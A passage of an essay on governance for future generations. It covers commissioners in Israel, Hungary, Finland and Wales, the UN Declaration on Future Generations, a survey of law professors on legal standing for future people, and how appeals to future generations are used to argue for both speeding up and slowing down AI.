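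Members also have to believe that they will be paid. If each of the seven or so elections in thirty years brings a 10% chance that a new government scraps the scheme, a member who lives long enough has slightly less than an even chance of being paid.

The scheme works worst for extinction risks. If an assembly backs a reckless AI policy and everybody dies, nobody is left to cut the bonuses. If the gamble succeeds, the auditors will probably be rich and perhaps grateful. Suppose each member earns $100,000 for caution and $150,000 for a successful gamble. Even with a 5% chance of killing everyone, the gamble pays $142,500 on average. Members would also fear for their own lives, but that fear would restrain them without any bonus.

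John raises a potentially helpful choice between judging decisions by how the world turned out and judging them by what the assembly knew at the time. The second approach would let auditors punish a reckless policy that happened to turn out well, but it would be hard for them to resent a risk that had made them rich. Lock-in is also a problem, because a dictator who had taken over by 2056 could tell the auditors what to conclude.

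### What became of the real ones

Governments have tried several of these ideas, mostly with the environment in mind.

| Body | Dates | What it can or could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Investigate government bodies; review and delay bills, except on defence and foreign affairs | Ended after one term |
| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | Suspend administrative decisions; seek action from the Constitutional Court | Became part of a broader ombudsman's office |
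| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993 | Seventeen MPs hold the government to its long-term goals | Still at work |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Since 2016 | Review and advise public bodies; report once every electoral term | Still at work |
| UN Declaration on Future Generations | 2024 | Sets out commitments, with no power to enforce them | Review due in 2028 |

The two bodies that could delay decisions lasted five and four years. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey report that Israel's parliament disbanded its commission partly because members thought it had too much power to interfere with them. Setälä adds that the official reason was doubt about whether the commissioner could legitimately represent future people, but that the real reason may have been that he opposed powerful present interests. John and MacAskill conclude that reformers should begin with modest bodies and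 build up to stronger ones. Four national cases can't prove much, but an office that could veto the training of new AI models would face opposition sooner than one concerned with forests.

The bodies that survive have less power, which has limited their results. According to BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*, the Welsh commissioner, Derek Walker, said he was frustrated at progress, and the audit office reported a failure to achieve "system-wide change". The Welsh Government is more positive. Its written answer from March 2026, Senedd's *WQ98173* (2026), credits the commissioner's office with helping to bring about a duty on socially responsible procurement. Walker wants the Welsh parliament to set up a Committee for the Future like Finland's, although Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey doubt that the Finnish committee represents future people, because its job is to promote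 long-term goals in general.

### What they say about AI

Officials appointed to speak for future people are the closest thing to a test of the disenfranchisement argument. If speaking for future people naturally leads to putting AI extinction risk first, these officials should be calling for that.

Wales is the best case to examine because it is the only country with a statutory role of this kind, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*. Walker's strategy for 2023 to 2030 names AI, and Knowledge Hub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024) summarises the aims as adopting AI in ways that support human rights, social wellbeing and fairness. The summary also mentions possible improvements in healthcare, transport and education, and notes that almost one in five people in Wales lack basic digital skills. These concerns are much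 closer to the critics' than to the longtermists'.

AI has not been prominent in the commissioner's work since then. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) has sections on climate and nature, health, culture and the Welsh language, the economy and food, but none on AI. In *A Warning from the Future* (Walker, 2026), the commissioner tells the newly elected government that people are suffering now partly because earlier governments put off preventing ill health and neglected energy resilience. He asks for action that would help both people alive today and those not yet born.

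The Welsh commissioner's priorities are weak evidence against the idea that anyone who takes up the cause of future people will put extinction first. The Welsh law of 2015 concerns sustainable development. Minnis (2026) explains in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* that it works through duties on Welsh public bodies, none of which trains the most powerful AI models. A commissioner who spent his time on loss of control would be neglecting the things he can change. He might also think the risk is small, and we can't tell from his priorities which reason explains them.

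Hungary's commissioner was responsible for protecting a constitutional right to a healthy environment. An office with that mandate could object to a data centre's water use, but it could object to a model that might escape human control only under a broad reading of the law. The Finnish committee has a wider remit, and in 2021 it questioned a language model, GPT-3, about the UN's development goals.

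Farsight's *How the UN Plans to Govern for Generations to Come* calls future generations "shadow interests" in present systems of government. Governments adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. The Declaration asks governments to share the benefits of new technologies and limit their risks, as one item in a long list that includes poverty, peace and the environment. It describes future generations as people who do not yet exist and will inherit the planet, which assumes that there will be future people.

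Governments put their AI commitments in a separate document, the Global Digital Compact, adopted the same day as the Declaration on Future Generations. In August 2025 the General Assembly followed up the Compact by creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Follow-up to the Declaration has been slower. According to Business News Wales' *Wales Marks 10 Years of Future Generations Commissioner Role* (2026), the UN has created a Special Envoy for Future Generations on the Welsh model. So at the UN, as in Wales, speaking for future generations and working on AI have mostly been separate jobs.

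In 2023 the AI company Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can elect a growing part of its board. Their purpose is to serve humanity's long-term benefit. This puts them closer to the decisions that matter than any commissioner for future generations has been. But the trustees elect their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. Future people have no control over either group.

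### What law professors would allow

Courts would be a more powerful place to speak for future people if judges agreed to hear cases on their behalf. Martínez and Winter asked 516 law professors in the English-speaking world how much the law protects various groups, how much it should, and whether there is a reasonable legal basis for letting each group sue.

The Environmental Law Institute reports that 99% of respondents would give access to the courts to people inside the country concerned, and 90% would give it to people outside. The figure was 74% for the environment, 68% for people living up to 100 years from now, and 59% for animals. Support was lowest, at 51%, for people living more than 100 years from now.

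The professors also thought the law protects people more than a century away far too little. In a 2021 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Winter says the gap between current and desired protection was larger for these people than for any other group, including animals and foreigners. The professors wanted the law to protect them more than three times as much as it does now, which would give them roughly the protection that people alive today already have. These results therefore support equal treatment, not the priority that step 1 requires.

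According to Verfassungsblog, 74.5% of the professors surveyed agreed that the law has feasible and predictable ways of influencing the long-term future, but only 40.9% agreed for the very long term. Their answers about AI were similar. A survey of opinions can't show that the professors are right, and one result suggests they were answering partly by feel. They rated environmental law as a better tool for protecting future generations than law as a whole, even though environmental law is part of the law. Winter suspects a known reasoning error, in which people judge a specific, vivid option more likely than the general one that contains it.

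In a follow-up, *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations*, Martínez and Winter (2023) challenge the assumption that only longtermists find these ideas appealing, though survey respondents give up nothing by agreeing with them.

### The same people, cited for opposite policies

Ord appeals to future people when he argues for reducing existential risk. So does the investor Marc Andreessen in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which says that slowing AI will cause deaths, hopes for a population of 50 billion or more, and lists "existential risk" and "sustainability" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. In 2026, the essay *What We Owe the Future* argued for keeping our grandchildren's choices open, while Walker cited future generations as a reason to prevent ill health.

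Even a neutral body would have to decide what counts as serving future people. John suggests several measures by which a futures assembly might judge itself, including annual GDP growth, the level of existential risk estimated by prediction markets, and an international treaty on beneficial AI. Choosing GDP growth would give an assembly a reason to speed up AI, while choosing either of the others would give it a reason to slow AI down. John would leave the choice to each assembly, but the goal to "promote the welfare of future generations" does not settle which measure to use.

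Economic growth is a weaker reason to hurry AI than it seems. Suppose that AI raises growth from 1.5% to 2% a year, and that governments delay it for ten years. People in 2150 would be about 11 times as rich as we are, instead of nearly 12 times. They probably wouldn't mind much. Bostrom's calculations show that the people who lose most from a delay are alive now, and someone who wants to hurry for the sake of the sick could argue for that without appealing to future generations.

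Rivalry is a better reason for speed. If a dictatorship would build powerful AI first and use it to rule for centuries, then people in 2150 would want its rivals to hurry. Whether that is so depends on a forecast of who would win and what the winner would do. Anyone making this argument should also welcome an agreement for all sides to slow down together. If they oppose one, future people probably aren't their main concern. Campaigners for a slowdown can be tested in a similar way, by whether they would oppose a pause that left one government in permanent control of AI.

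### Questions to ask a proxy

A proxy is easier to believe if she sometimes bears the sacrifice she recommends, which is the test in the 2026 essay. The test applies to charities as well as companies, so a charity that works on extinction risk should be able to name some present harm that deserves the next dollar more than its own work does. A single concession could be good publicity, so it is more convincing if it required a substantial sacrifice. Israel's commissioner lost his job, which may count as passing this test.

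Another way to test an appeal to future generations is to reverse the policy and see whether the sentence still works. "Future generations deserve the benefits of AI" and "future generations deserve protection from AI" sound equally good, so neither is informative until the speaker says which people she means, when they will live, and what would happen to them otherwise. Others can examine a proxy's claim about people born under a particular lending system in 2080, or about people an AI disaster would kill in 2050, more easily than a claim on behalf of trillions.

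Future people can't correct whoever speaks for them, so living people have to. The Welsh commissioner has an auditor looking at the same public bodies and a parliament that can question him, while a billionaire who describes himself as humanity's trustee may have nobody to correct him. More than 220,000 babies, all future people when the commissioner's post began, have since been born in Wales, and the oldest will soon be able to tell him whether he judged their interests correctly.

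People born later should also be able to revise decisions about AI, so what a proxy asks for on their behalf matters as much as what she predicts they will want. An AI safety agency with strong powers would let them do this if it needed a renewal vote every ten years, but not if later parliaments were unable to abolish it.
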